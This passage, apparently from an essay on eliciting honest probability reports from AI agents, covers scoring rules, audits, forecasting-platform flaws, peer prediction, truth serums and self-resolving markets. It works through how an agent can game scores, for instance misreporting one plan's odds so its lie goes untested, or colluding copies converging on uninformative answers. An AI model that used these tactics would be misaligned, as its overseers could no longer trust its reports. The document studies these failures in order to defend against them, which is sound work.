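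The median best-fitting probability for "probably" was 0.66 in the neutral statements and 0.85 in the unwelcome ones. For "possibly", the medians were 0.55 and 0.74. The students seem to have treated part of the hedge as tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert acknowledge that wording may account for some of the difference, because only the unwelcome statements were about the listener.

Listeners can make this adjustment when they shouldn't, mistaking sincere doubt for politeness. They can also fail to make it when they should. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement but sometimes take it literally. A number removes this ambiguity, provided the speaker doesn't soften it too. An agent that is 0.95 sure the manager's plan will fail, but says 0.7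 to be kind, adds about 0.06 to its expected Brier loss.

Teigen's review describes other things that wording conveys. "There is a small chance of data loss" draws attention to the loss and "data loss is unlikely" to its absence, though a speaker might use either for a credence of 0.1. "A risk" and "a hope" show whether the speaker wants the outcome. "I am certain" refers to the speaker's own knowledge, and "it is certain" refers to the facts. In one experiment, people put the same event at 70 per cent with the first wording and 60 per cent with the second. Numbers also make a speaker seem more expert, and people prefer less strongly to receive them when the probability is only roughly known.

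The speaker can keep nearly all of this by adding the number to the hedge. "I'm sorry to say that the plan will probably fail (0.95)" is still polite, and its credence is clear. The two sides need to agree that only the number is scored, so that an agent that says "a slight risk (0.4)" can't later claim credit for "slight". The manager may still plan around the wrong impression if the word is more noticeable than the number, and should question any word and number that don't match.

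One of the Canadian analysts' internal drafts described a war as "very unlikely [1/10]", but the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, then wrote that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement, but the officer who drafted the report had meant it as a warning. Sixteen years later, the officer still regretted that he had not insisted on giving the figure.

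## What happens to the score when only some claims resolve?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and for many claims nobody establishes one. Lehner and colleagues' raters, for instance, left about a fifth of the predicted events unsettled. Claims about the migration might fail to resolve for several reasons.

| Kind of claim | Example | What prevents a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | "The new database will still meet our needs in 2036" | The manager needs to judge the agent long before then |
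| Counterfactual | "Without the backup team, the migration would have failed" | Nobody can observe what did not happen |
| Costly to check | "Every scanned contract matches its paper original" | Somebody would have to read every contract |
| Ambiguous | "The staff will have settled in by April" | Two honest checkers could disagree |
| Evaluative | "Moving to the new database was the right decision" | The answer depends on values as well as facts |

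An unresolved claim has no score. The effect on honesty depends on whether true claims and false claims are equally likely to resolve.

### When truth does not affect the chance of resolution

Let r be the probability that a claim resolves, and suppose it is the same whether the claim is true or false. If only resolved claims count, the agent's expected Brier loss is:

r[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The agent still does best to report its credence, because multiplying every expected loss by the same r doesn't change which is smallest. But the penalty for a misreport falls from (q − p)² to r(q − p)². In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for language models' reports of how much each part of a question influenced their answers. They checked some of the parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changed.

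The smaller penalty matters if the agent also gains from being believed. If an agent with credence p gains λ for each unit of credence it reports, its best report is p + λ/2 when every claim resolves. When a claim resolves with probability r, the best report rises to p + λ/(2r), up to a maximum of 1. With a credence of 0.7 and a λ of 0.2, the agent reports 0.8 if the claim is sure to resolve and 0.9 if the chance is one half. If the chance is one third or less, it reports 1.

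### When true claims resolve more often than false ones

The manager's original agreement with the agent voids the claim if the directors cancel the migration before the deadline. Directors rarely cancel a project that is going well. Suppose they would never cancel a migration that was going to pass the test, but would cancel half of those that were going to fail. Let a be the chance that the claim resolves if the migration would pass, and b the chance if it would fail, so that a is 1 and b is 0.5. The expected loss is:

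pa(1 − q)² + (1 − p)bq²

This is smallest when:

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

An agent that is 0.7 sure the migration would pass therefore minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82, which lowers that loss from 0.137 to 0.124.

The formula gives the agent's credence that the migration will pass, given that the claim resolves. So 0.82 is an honest estimate of how likely success is if the directors don't cancel. A manager who takes it as the chance of having a working database on 2 March will be too optimistic.

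Switching to the log score doesn't help, because every strictly proper rule has the same best report here. The distortion multiplies the agent's odds by a/b, turning 7 to 3 into 14 to 3. If the manager knows a and b, they can divide the reported odds by a/b to recover 0.7. They could also divide the loss by a when a claim proves true and by b when it proves false, which makes 0.7 the best report again. But the agent may know much better than the manager how often failures go unrecorded.

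The distortion is greatest for claims that can resolve in only one direction. "The new database has a security flaw" resolves as true once somebody finds a flaw, but no search can prove that there are none. This makes b zero, so a forecaster with any credence above zero gets the best expected score by reporting 1.

### How forecasting sites rewarded exaggeration

The same problem can arise even if every claim resolves, when scores are averaged over time. Good Judgment Open and similar sites let forecasters revise their credences daily, and average the daily Brier losses. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline closes as soon as it happens. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that the score is not proper if the average covers only the days before the question closed.

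They give the example of an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question resolves as false after a year. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0 from then on. If the event happens, those two weeks are the forecaster's whole record, and the loss is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and the loss is (2/52)q². The expected loss is:

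0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²

This is the earlier formula with a equal to 1 and b equal to 2/52. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 does best by reporting 0.74, which has an expected loss of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for reporting 0.1. Less extreme cases still distort the forecast. If an event has a 0.6 chance of happening halfway through the question's term and can't happen later, the best report is 0.75.

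Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's probability started too high and then fell, which is roughly what the rule would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately, and we can't rule out from one question that forecasters just overestimated the chance.

They fix this by weighting each day by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 0.1. But questions that resolve early count for little, which can annoy forecasters who were right.

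Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same rule. If a question resolves early, the site gives every remaining day until the scheduled close a score of 0 and includes those days in the average. Without this rule, forecasters asked whether a new human would land on the Moon before 2030 could start near 100 per cent, because the question could only resolve early as a yes, and lower their forecasts later. Metaculus calls this "score truncation", whereas Sempere and Lawsen call the same fix not truncating. Metaculus seems to have dealt with the problem long before their paper, since its *New scoring system* (2016) announced that averaging over time fixed a concern about early resolutions.

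It is less clear whether the other sites changed. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the US intelligence tournament, where other participants voted against correcting it. It also said its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. But GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, still describes multiplying a forecaster's average score relative to the crowd by the percentage of "possible days" on which they had a forecast. It doesn't mention a fix or specify whether days after an early close count as possible. CSET-Foretell, which Sempere and Lawsen also criticised, later became part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to the initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was still using a relative Brier score in September 2024, on software from the same company.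 It has since closed.

The migration claim avoids this problem because it resolves at a fixed time. If it resolved on whatever day the work finished, the manager would need to weight the days by the original schedule.

Even with the right weights, a speaker may care less about scores that arrive later. One of CSET-Foretell's top forecasters explained his forecast on an antitrust question by saying that a positive resolution would bring him many points soon, while a negative one would take years, by which time he probably wouldn't care. If a speaker cares half as much about a loss that arrives late, b is in effect 0.5. Releasing all scores on the scheduled date, whichever way a claim resolves, removes this bias but delays the reward for everyone.

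### Random audits

If checking every claim would take too long, the manager can check a random sample. Suppose the agent gives credences for 200 claims that a scanned contract matches its original, and the manager has time to check 20. After the agent has entered its credences, a computer picks 20 claims at random. The manager divides the loss on each of these by the audit rate, 0.1, so a loss of 0.49 becomes 4.9. Unchecked claims count as zero. Each claim has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, and its loss is multiplied by ten if it is, so the expected penalty for a misreport returns to (q − p)².

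Dividing the losses by the audit rate matters when the agent has other interests. At an audit rate of 0.1, the agent with a λ of 0.2 would claim certainty if the manager left the losses as they were, but would report 0.8 after the division. The division doesn't give the manager any more information about the agent, though. When every claim resolved, the manager needed 84 claims to detect an agent that believed 0.7 and reported 0.5. With these audits, the manager needs about 880 claims and would check 88 of them.

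Auditing only some claims also makes the score much more variable. For an honest agent with a credence of 0.7, the variance of the loss is about 22 times as high at a 10 per cent audit rate as with full auditing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured a similar effect on payments to language-model agents that reported how likely their contributions were to be relevant. At the same audit rate, the variance was 15.4 times the full-audit level in a web-search task and 30.1 times in a task about diagnosing database faults. The extra variance doesn't affect an agent that is indifferent to risk, but it gives a cautious contractor more reason to stay near 0.5. A contractor may also be unable to pay a penalty ten times the usual size.

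The manager might prefer to audit the boldest claims, but this can reward false reports unless each loss is divided by the chance of an audit. Suppose that chance equals the reported credence and the losses aren't adjusted. An agent whose credence is 0.7 then does best to report 0, because a claim reported at 0 is never audited. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where audits concentrated on the factors that the agent reported as important. An agent that maximised its score reported no influence for 36.9 per cent of the factors. When the auditor reserved a tenth of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report, about 98 per cent of the reports were truthful. Five language models responded in much the same way when they saw the payoff for each possible report, but much less so when they had only a description of the audit policy.

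Dividing each loss by the audit rate that applied would also remove the incentive, as long as no rate is zero. Fixing the rates before the agent speaks is simpler for the manager, perhaps with a higher rate for contracts worth more.

### Deadlines with a default outcome

A claim that can be confirmed but never refuted needs a deadline, after which it counts as false if unconfirmed. For example, "The new database has a security flaw" could become "The security team will have confirmed a flaw in the new database by 1 June". The new claim always resolves, so a and b are both 1 and the agent has no reason to exaggerate.

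But the new claim is less relevant because it also depends on how hard the team looks. If the agent is 0.7 sure that a flaw exists and gives the team a 0.5 chance of confirming it by June if it does, its credence in the new claim is 0.35. To find out how likely a flaw is, the manager also has to ask for the 0.5 or estimate it.

A default can also fix the cancellation clause. If a cancelled migration counts as a failure, the agent's best report is again 0.7. But the directors might cancel because another company has bought theirs, and the agent would then lose points for a reason unrelated to the work. The manager could void the claim if the migration is cancelled because of a takeover or one of a few other listed events, and count every other cancellation as a failure.

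Some of the data needed to resolve a question may also be unavailable when it closes. When GJ Open asks about the highest or lowest value over a period, it uses the latest data available on the closing date. Forecasters know this rule in advance, so they can allow for late figures. If the manager made up a default afterwards, they could choose the outcome.

### Conditional claims

If a manager hires a backup team for a migration, the claim that the migration would have failed without the team can never be resolved. But before deciding whether to hire the team, the manager can ask the agent for two credences, one for success with the team and one for success without it. The manager then scores the credence for the option chosen and voids the other. GJ Open also voids its conditional questions when the condition doesn't occur.

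The two credences may not show whether the backup team helps. If the manager usually hires one when a migration is in trouble, the team's presence is evidence of trouble. The agent could then honestly give success a lower credence with the team than without it, even if it thinks a team always improves the chances.

The agent may also be able to choose which credence the manager tests. Suppose the manager will choose whichever of two plans the agent says is more likely to succeed. The agent believes that moving the records gradually has a 0.6 chance of success and moving them all in one night has a 0.05 chance. If it reports honestly, the manager chooses the gradual plan and the agent expects a Brier loss of 0.24. If it instead reports 0 for the gradual plan and 0.05 for the one-night plan, the manager chooses the one-night plan, which the agent expects to fail. The agent then expects a loss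 of about 0.05, and nobody finds out that it lied about the gradual plan.

Both problems disappear if the manager chooses partly at random, based only on the agent's reports and a lottery. The manager could take the plan with the higher credence nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten, then divide the agent's loss by the probability of choosing the plan that was taken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this method is strictly proper if every option has some chance of being chosen. In the example, the same lie would raise the agent's expected loss from 0.29 to 0.65.

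The drawback is that the manager must sometimes take the worse option. Few managers would risk their customers' records for a better scoring system, though they might accept the risk for small, everyday decisions. Making the worse option very unlikely reduces this problem but increases the variance of the score, because the loss for a plan chosen with 1 per cent probability is multiplied by 100.

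### Nearer proxy claims

When a claim won't resolve for years, the manager can score a related claim that resolves sooner. The agent can't wait until 2036 to learn whether the new database still meets the company's needs, but the company can test next month whether the database can handle twice the current number of users.

The manager then learns how well the agent predicts load tests, which may be weak evidence of how well it judges the next ten years. The agent can connect the two by stating how the test would change its view, as with the trial run. Suppose it gives the database a 0.7 chance of passing. It also gives the database a 0.8 chance of meeting the company's needs in 2036 if it passes, and a 0.3 chance if it fails. Its overall probability for the 2036 claim is then 0.65. The manager can score the 0.7 next month, but the 0.8 and the 0.3 remain untested, so an agent that wanted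 to exaggerate the database's prospects could inflate those two numbers.

Using several proxies would leave less room for this. A growing backlog of repairs, rising costs and complaints from staff might each be an early sign that the database was becoming inadequate. Each claim would need its own credence, and the manager should be careful about proxies that the agent can influence, because an agent that runs the database could tune it for the load test and neglect everything else.

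### Letting a panel decide

A panel can resolve an ambiguous or evaluative claim to a probability instead of forcing it to be true or false. Suppose five people consider whether the staff had "settled in by April". Each writes down a figure between 0 and 1, and the average, t, becomes the outcome. The agent's Brier loss is (q − t)². If m is the value of t that the agent expects on average, its expected loss is:

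(q − m)² + variance of t

The agent's report doesn't affect the variance, so the agent does best to report m. The best report is also m under the log score if the manager computes it as t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q). Disagreement within the panel therefore adds noise to the score but doesn't weaken the agent's incentive to report honestly.

However, the agent's honest report is its forecast of the panel's average. If it is 0.9 sure that the staff have settled in but expects the panel to average 0.6, because two members dislike the new system, it will report 0.6. For a claim such as "Moving to the new database was the right decision", this forecast may be all the manager wants, provided the manager would trust the panel members' judgement anyway. For a factual claim, the agent will learn any bias the panel has.

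The alternative is to void claims that the panel can't agree on, but this may bring back the problem with a and b. If successes are easy to recognise and people argue over failures, voiding the disputed claims removes more failures than successes, and the agent gains by exaggerating.

Forecasters already have to place a lot of trust in whoever resolves their questions. GJ Open may refer a disputed outcome to outside experts or void the question, but it makes the final decision itself. It generally doesn't tell forecasters how it would rule on hypothetical cases. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's team also had sole discretion over the correct answer. Such discretion may be reasonable for a site with no stake in the outcome, but the manager has a stake if a poor score reduces the agent's payment.

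The manager could let the agent reject one or two proposed panel members before it states its credence. The members should separately write down their figures and reasons before they discuss the claim or see the agent's credence. They should also hear from people other than the agent, because an agent that has reported 0.9 has an incentive to persuade them that the staff are happy.

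## Can a credence be scored without learning the truth?

A claim such as "Without the backup team, the migration would have failed" never resolves, and a proxy claim can give only indirect evidence about it. The manager can still ask several agents for a credence and score each answer against the others, or check whether one agent's credences are consistent with one another.

### Paying for agreement

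In the simplest scheme, two agents each give a probability separately, and each is penalized by the squared gap between their reports. An agent does best by guessing what the other will say and reporting the figure it expects on average, as it would if scored against a panel's average.

Suppose each agent reads a different half of the migration's logs. Before reading, both assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim about the backup team. Each half correctly indicates whether the claim is true 80 per cent of the time, and errors in the two halves are independent given the truth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the following figures.

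| The agent's half of the logs | Its credence in the claim | Chance that the other agent's credence is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Counts against the claim | 0.69 | 0.62 |

An agent with a credence of 0.69 expects an honest partner to report 0.87 on average, so it does best to report 0.87 itself. An agent with a credence of 0.97 does best to report 0.91. But the partner makes the same adjustment, so both adjust again, to about 0.89 and 0.90. If they keep adjusting, both end up reporting 0.90, their credence before they read the logs, and the manager learns nothing from their reading. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) write in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that payments for agreement elicit only common knowledge.

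Any other fixed number would serve the agents equally well. If both always report 0.5, neither can gain by changing its report.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, a method that uses the other agent's report without rewarding a match. The manager treats each agent's report as a sign of what that agent saw, calculates from it how likely the other agent is to give each possible report, and uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the other agent's actual report.

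In the example, reporting 0.69 amounts to forecasting a 0.62 chance that the other agent will report 0.97, and reporting 0.97 amounts to forecasting a 0.78 chance. An agent whose half of the logs counts against the claim believes the chance is 0.62, so it expects a Brier loss of 0.237 if it honestly reports 0.69 and 0.265 if it reports 0.97. A simple bonus for giving the same answer would instead encourage it to report 0.97, because it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to do so.

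Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by lying if the others are honest. The manager has to know the figures in the table to calculate the forecasts, which is a demanding requirement when nobody can check the claim.

The agents' evidence must also be related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, describes an attempt, rejected by an automated reviewer, to elicit honest grades by peer prediction. The paper notes that when a score depends on something unrelated to what an agent has seen, the agent does at least as well by giving the same report every time.

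*Theorist Toolbox* adds that honesty is only one of several equilibria, and that agents can score at least as well in an uninformative one. In the log example they score much better. If both agents report 0.97 regardless of what they have read, each loses 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when both are honest.

### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a method that doesn't require the manager to know the agents' starting beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. Respondents also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

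Suppose 100 agents each read a different part of the logs, with the same reliability as before. Agents with a credence of 0.97 predict that 22 per cent of the group will report 0.69, and agents with a credence of 0.69 predict 38 per cent. If the claim is false, about 80 agents will report 0.69. The average prediction is then 34 per cent, so that answer scores ln(0.80/0.34), or 0.85. If the claim is true, about 20 agents will report 0.69. The average prediction is then 24 per cent, so the answer scores −0.19.

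An agent whose credence is 0.69 gives those two cases probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69, so it expects a score of 0.13 from an honest report and −0.31 from reporting 0.97. It does best to be honest even though it expects most of the group to disagree with it, which is the property Prelec emphasises.

The proof makes strong assumptions. According to *Collective Revelation*, results of this type treat each person's belief as the outcome of an independent random event and assume that everybody knows how those events are distributed. The original result also needs a large group, though later variants work with small ones.

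The method has had some success with people. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful. The experiment could detect false answers because the researchers knew which items were invented, whereas nobody knows whether the claim about the backup team is true.

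### A market that resolves itself

Peer prediction and the truth serum collect separate answers, which the manager then has to combine. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a market in which agents take turns and build on each other's reports.

1. An agent arrives with some private evidence, sees every earlier report, and states a credence. Each agent speaks once.
2. After each report, a random draw closes the market with a small probability, α. Otherwise the next agent arrives.
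3. When the market closes, the final report takes the place of the truth, and Hanson's market scoring rule gives each earlier agent its own log score minus that of the report it replaced.
4. The last few agents, including the final one, receive a flat fee instead.

If the final report is r, an agent that changed the credence from q₀ to q scores:

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose an agent lowers the credence in the backup-team claim from 0.90 to 0.69. The agent scores about 0.71 if later agents find more evidence against the claim and the market closes at 0.30, but about −0.2 if the market closes at 0.95.

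The final agent's credence is a reasonable substitute for the truth because that agent has seen all the earlier reports. If those reports were honest, the final agent can work out what evidence each agent had, and its credence combines all that evidence.

The flat fee is there because an agent scored against one that reports soon afterwards can gain by misleading it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first agent's evidence will move its credence to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second agent has almost no evidence of its own. If the first agent's credence moves to 0.49 and it reports this truthfully, the second agent stays close to 0.49, and the first agent's log score against that report is −0.69. If the first agent instead claims 0.99, the second agent believes it and also reports about 0.99, so the first agent scores about −0.06. The lie scores higher because the log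 score rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement.

The lie is no longer profitable if enough agents with their own evidence report before the market closes, because their evidence outweighs the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a formula for the number needed, k, and give the flat fee to the last k agents so that everybody else is at least k places from the end. In the log example, where each agent's evidence is one of two kinds and is right 80 per cent of the time, six agents are enough by this formula. More are needed when evidence comes in fine gradations, because an agent can then tell a smaller lie, which takes more reports to correct.

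The closing time is random because an agent that is sure of a flat fee has no reason to be honest. To average 20 scored agents plus six on the flat fee, the manager would set α to 1 in 26, which would give each agent a 79 per cent chance of being scored when it spoke.

### What the market guarantees

The proof that honesty pays in this market rests on five assumptions:

- The agents are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about each other.
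- They share a common prior, which means that they agree on how likely the claim was at the start and on what each piece of evidence would show.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different credences, so that a report reveals what the agent saw.
- Their evidence is independent once the truth is given.
- Nobody's evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

Given these assumptions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. An agent that expects everyone else to be honest, and believes what they have reported, has a lower expected score if it reports anything other than its honest view. They also prove a weaker result for cases where the manager can't tell how finely graded the evidence is. In those cases, no agent can gain more than a small amount by lying, and the manager can choose how small that amount is.

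The result does not rule out other equilibria. If every agent expects the others to repeat 0.9 regardless of the evidence, it does best to repeat 0.9 too. The market makes this unattractive because repeating the previous report improves nothing, so every agent after the first earns zero. The first can earn something by moving the market's starting figure to 0.9. The market therefore has an advantage over the simpler form of peer prediction, in which the agents who always said 0.97 did better than honest ones.

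Small changes to the design can remove this protection. A manager who wanted to pay agents sooner might score each report against the one made a fixed number of places later, instead of the final one. If that number is even, agents can alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each agent then earns an infinite payoff, because its report reverses the previous one and matches the one it is scored against.

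The manager could also fill the last k places with people they trust. Honesty would then depend on the manager having enough trustworthy people with their own evidence, rather than on the agents' expectations about an unknown final speaker. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step and note that the few tests of earlier methods have had mixed results.

### Experiments with reciprocal scoring

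The best-known experiments tested reciprocal scoring, a simpler method that is close to rewarding agreement. A manager divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in the 2021 preprint *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasters who expect the other group to be accurate will do best by looking for the truth.

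Karger and colleagues recognise that rewarding agreement can fail to encourage research. If three forecasters win a prize only when they all give the same number of future pandemic deaths, they could all answer zero without doing any work. But if everyone knows that one of them always researches the question carefully, and expects careful research to lead to one answer, the others have to do the research too. A forecaster who has read an obscure article might still ignore it because they expect the other group not to have seen it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent.

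Their first study used questions that would resolve within a month, so they could check the answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, the second could win them for coming close to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and the third entered a lottery that did not depend on their forecasts.

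The group scored on accuracy had a median error 0.53 standard deviations below the lottery group's average, and the group scored against the panel had a median error 0.52 below it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The lottery group's own median was only 0.34 below its average, so both incentives helped. On a second measure, which included forecasts of the range of likely outcomes, scoring on accuracy did slightly better than scoring against the panel (0.61 vs. 0.51, p = 0.03).

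This is encouraging evidence for scoring people against experts, but a weak test of forecasters scoring each other. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants predicted the answers of a separate expert panel, so the study was closer to scoring against a proxy. The panel members could win prizes for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, so the participants' target was tied to the truth. The manager has no such target for the claim about the backup team.

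The second study came closer to that case. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each member was paid according to how close their forecasts came to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

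The forecasts were too low despite the agreement between the teams. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The ranking of policies could still be right, and Karger and colleagues found later research that supported parts of it, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But both teams could read the same models and news reports, so they might have agreed because they made the same mistake. Seven of the 19 members who completed a survey afterwards said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by 15 per cent on average.

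### Resolving a claim from the evidence submitted

Another response to shared mistakes is to look at the evidence itself. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as credences. When no outside outcome will settle the question, the market closes after collecting a fixed number of pieces of evidence, and that evidence decides the result.

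The main example is which language model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that gets it right. Suppose the market has collected 100 questions, and one model has answered 70 correctly and the other 50. The market then picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that did better. If the temperature in the formula for these odds is set to 0.1, the first model wins with a probability of 0.88. Picking at random reduces the temptation to withhold evidence, because a single question shifts the odds only slightly, whereas under a simple majority it could decide a close contest. The proposal includes a proof that traders can gain only a little by withholding evidence or misreporting their credences.

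A credence in this market is a forecast of how the market will resolve, which may differ from a credence in the original claim. If traders mostly submit arithmetic questions, the market may resolve in favor of the model that is better at arithmetic. Somebody also has to check that the evidence is genuine. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues reject peer prediction for this because its guarantees fail when the people checking the evidence also trade. They propose that a language model check each piece of evidence and that traders who dispute its verdict stake money.

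In a version for the manager, the question might be which of two databases answers customers' searches better, and each agent would submit test searches. The backup-team claim is harder because people can disagree about whether a log entry supports it.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models' written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give its answer, once before reading a second participant's answer and once after. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert never sees the correct answer.

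In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on an ordinary model judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

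Small experts often did better than large ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert too weak to solve the problem has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. In contrast, a model judge that simply rated the answers did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

The scores were much less reliable on individual questions. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. A manager could use them to compare agents over many questions, but one score is not reliable enough to show whether a particular answer was honest. The experiments scored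 written answers and their reasoning, not credences, so they don't show that a model would report 0.69 when it believed 0.69.

### When the participants make the same mistake

All of these methods can fail if the participants coordinate. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four in which one, two or three participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but deception scored better when at least half of the group was deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty still scored better when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover only a participant who deceives alone, and the researchers describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

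For human participants, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate their answers. Secrecy does little when the participants are copies of one language model, because their answers can match without communication. If the copies all tend to answer 0.9 when unsure, they will reach the uninformative equilibrium.

The market can fail even when every copy is honest, because it relies on their evidence being independent given the truth. Suppose ten copies read different parts of the logs, and each misinterprets the same harmless warning as evidence against the claim. One such misreading lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.69. If each copy treats the earlier reports as independent evidence, the tenth will put the claim's probability below 1 in 100,000. The market uses this final report in place of the truth, so it rewards the earlier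 copies for moving towards a figure based on the same mistake. Copies that knew they shared errors could discount the repeated evidence, but the proof that honesty is their best strategy would no longer apply.

The manager can use models from different companies, though these may have learned some of the same errors from similar training data. In one test with models from different families, Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction still worked and that small experts kept their advantage. A better safeguard is to mix in claims the manager can check, without telling the agents which ones they are. If the agents agree with each other but do badly on those claims, their agreement on the others deserves little weight.

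### Checking credences against each other

The manager can also test an agent without any peers, because some sets of credences are faulty whatever the truth is. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.7 to the claim that the migration would have failed without the backup team, and 0.5 to the claim that it would not have failed. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

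An agent's credence in a claim can be treated as the price it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. An agent with credence 0.7 in P and 0.5 in not-P would pay 70 cents for a ticket on P and 50 cents for a ticket on not-P. Only one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses 20 cents whichever claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

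The same fault appears in the Brier score. Taking 0.1 off each credence gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.

| Credences in P / not-P | Total Brier loss if P is true | Total Brier loss if P is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The corrected pair scores 0.02 better whether or not P is true, so the manager can penalize the agent by 0.02 without waiting to find out. In general, if the two credences add up to 1 + e, the avoidable loss is e²/2.

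Other checks are similar. A credence that the migration will finish by 1 March must not be higher than a credence that it will finish by 15 March. The credence that two things will both happen must equal the credence in the first times the credence in the second given the first. When an agent fails one of these checks, the manager can use "Resolve".

An agent that sees the related questions together can pass a consistency check by giving any number for P and subtracting it from 1 for not-P. The manager should therefore ask the questions separately and word them differently. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because the manager can put each question in a new conversation where the model has no access to its earlier answers.

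Paleka and colleagues automated these checks for language models that forecast world events. Their system generates sets of related questions and measures inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting at the model's probabilities. They found that forecasters with more coherent credences also tended to have better Brier scores once the events resolved. An 8-billion-parameter model became much more consistent in its long-term predictions after training on forecasting questions. Coherence may therefore be a useful early indicator of accuracy for claims that resolve far in the future. But the correlation could arise because more capable models are better at both coherence and forecasting, and it may weaken if developers train models specifically to pass the checks.

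Coherent credences can also all be wrong. An agent that gives 0.95 to P and 0.05 to not-P passes the first check. If P is false, its total Brier loss is 1.81, more than twice the 0.74 of the agent whose credences added up to 1.2. It could give 0.95 to a hundred false claims and 0.05 to their denials, and comparing those credences with one another would not reveal the mistake.

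## Can a speaker evade by choosing which claims to put a number on?

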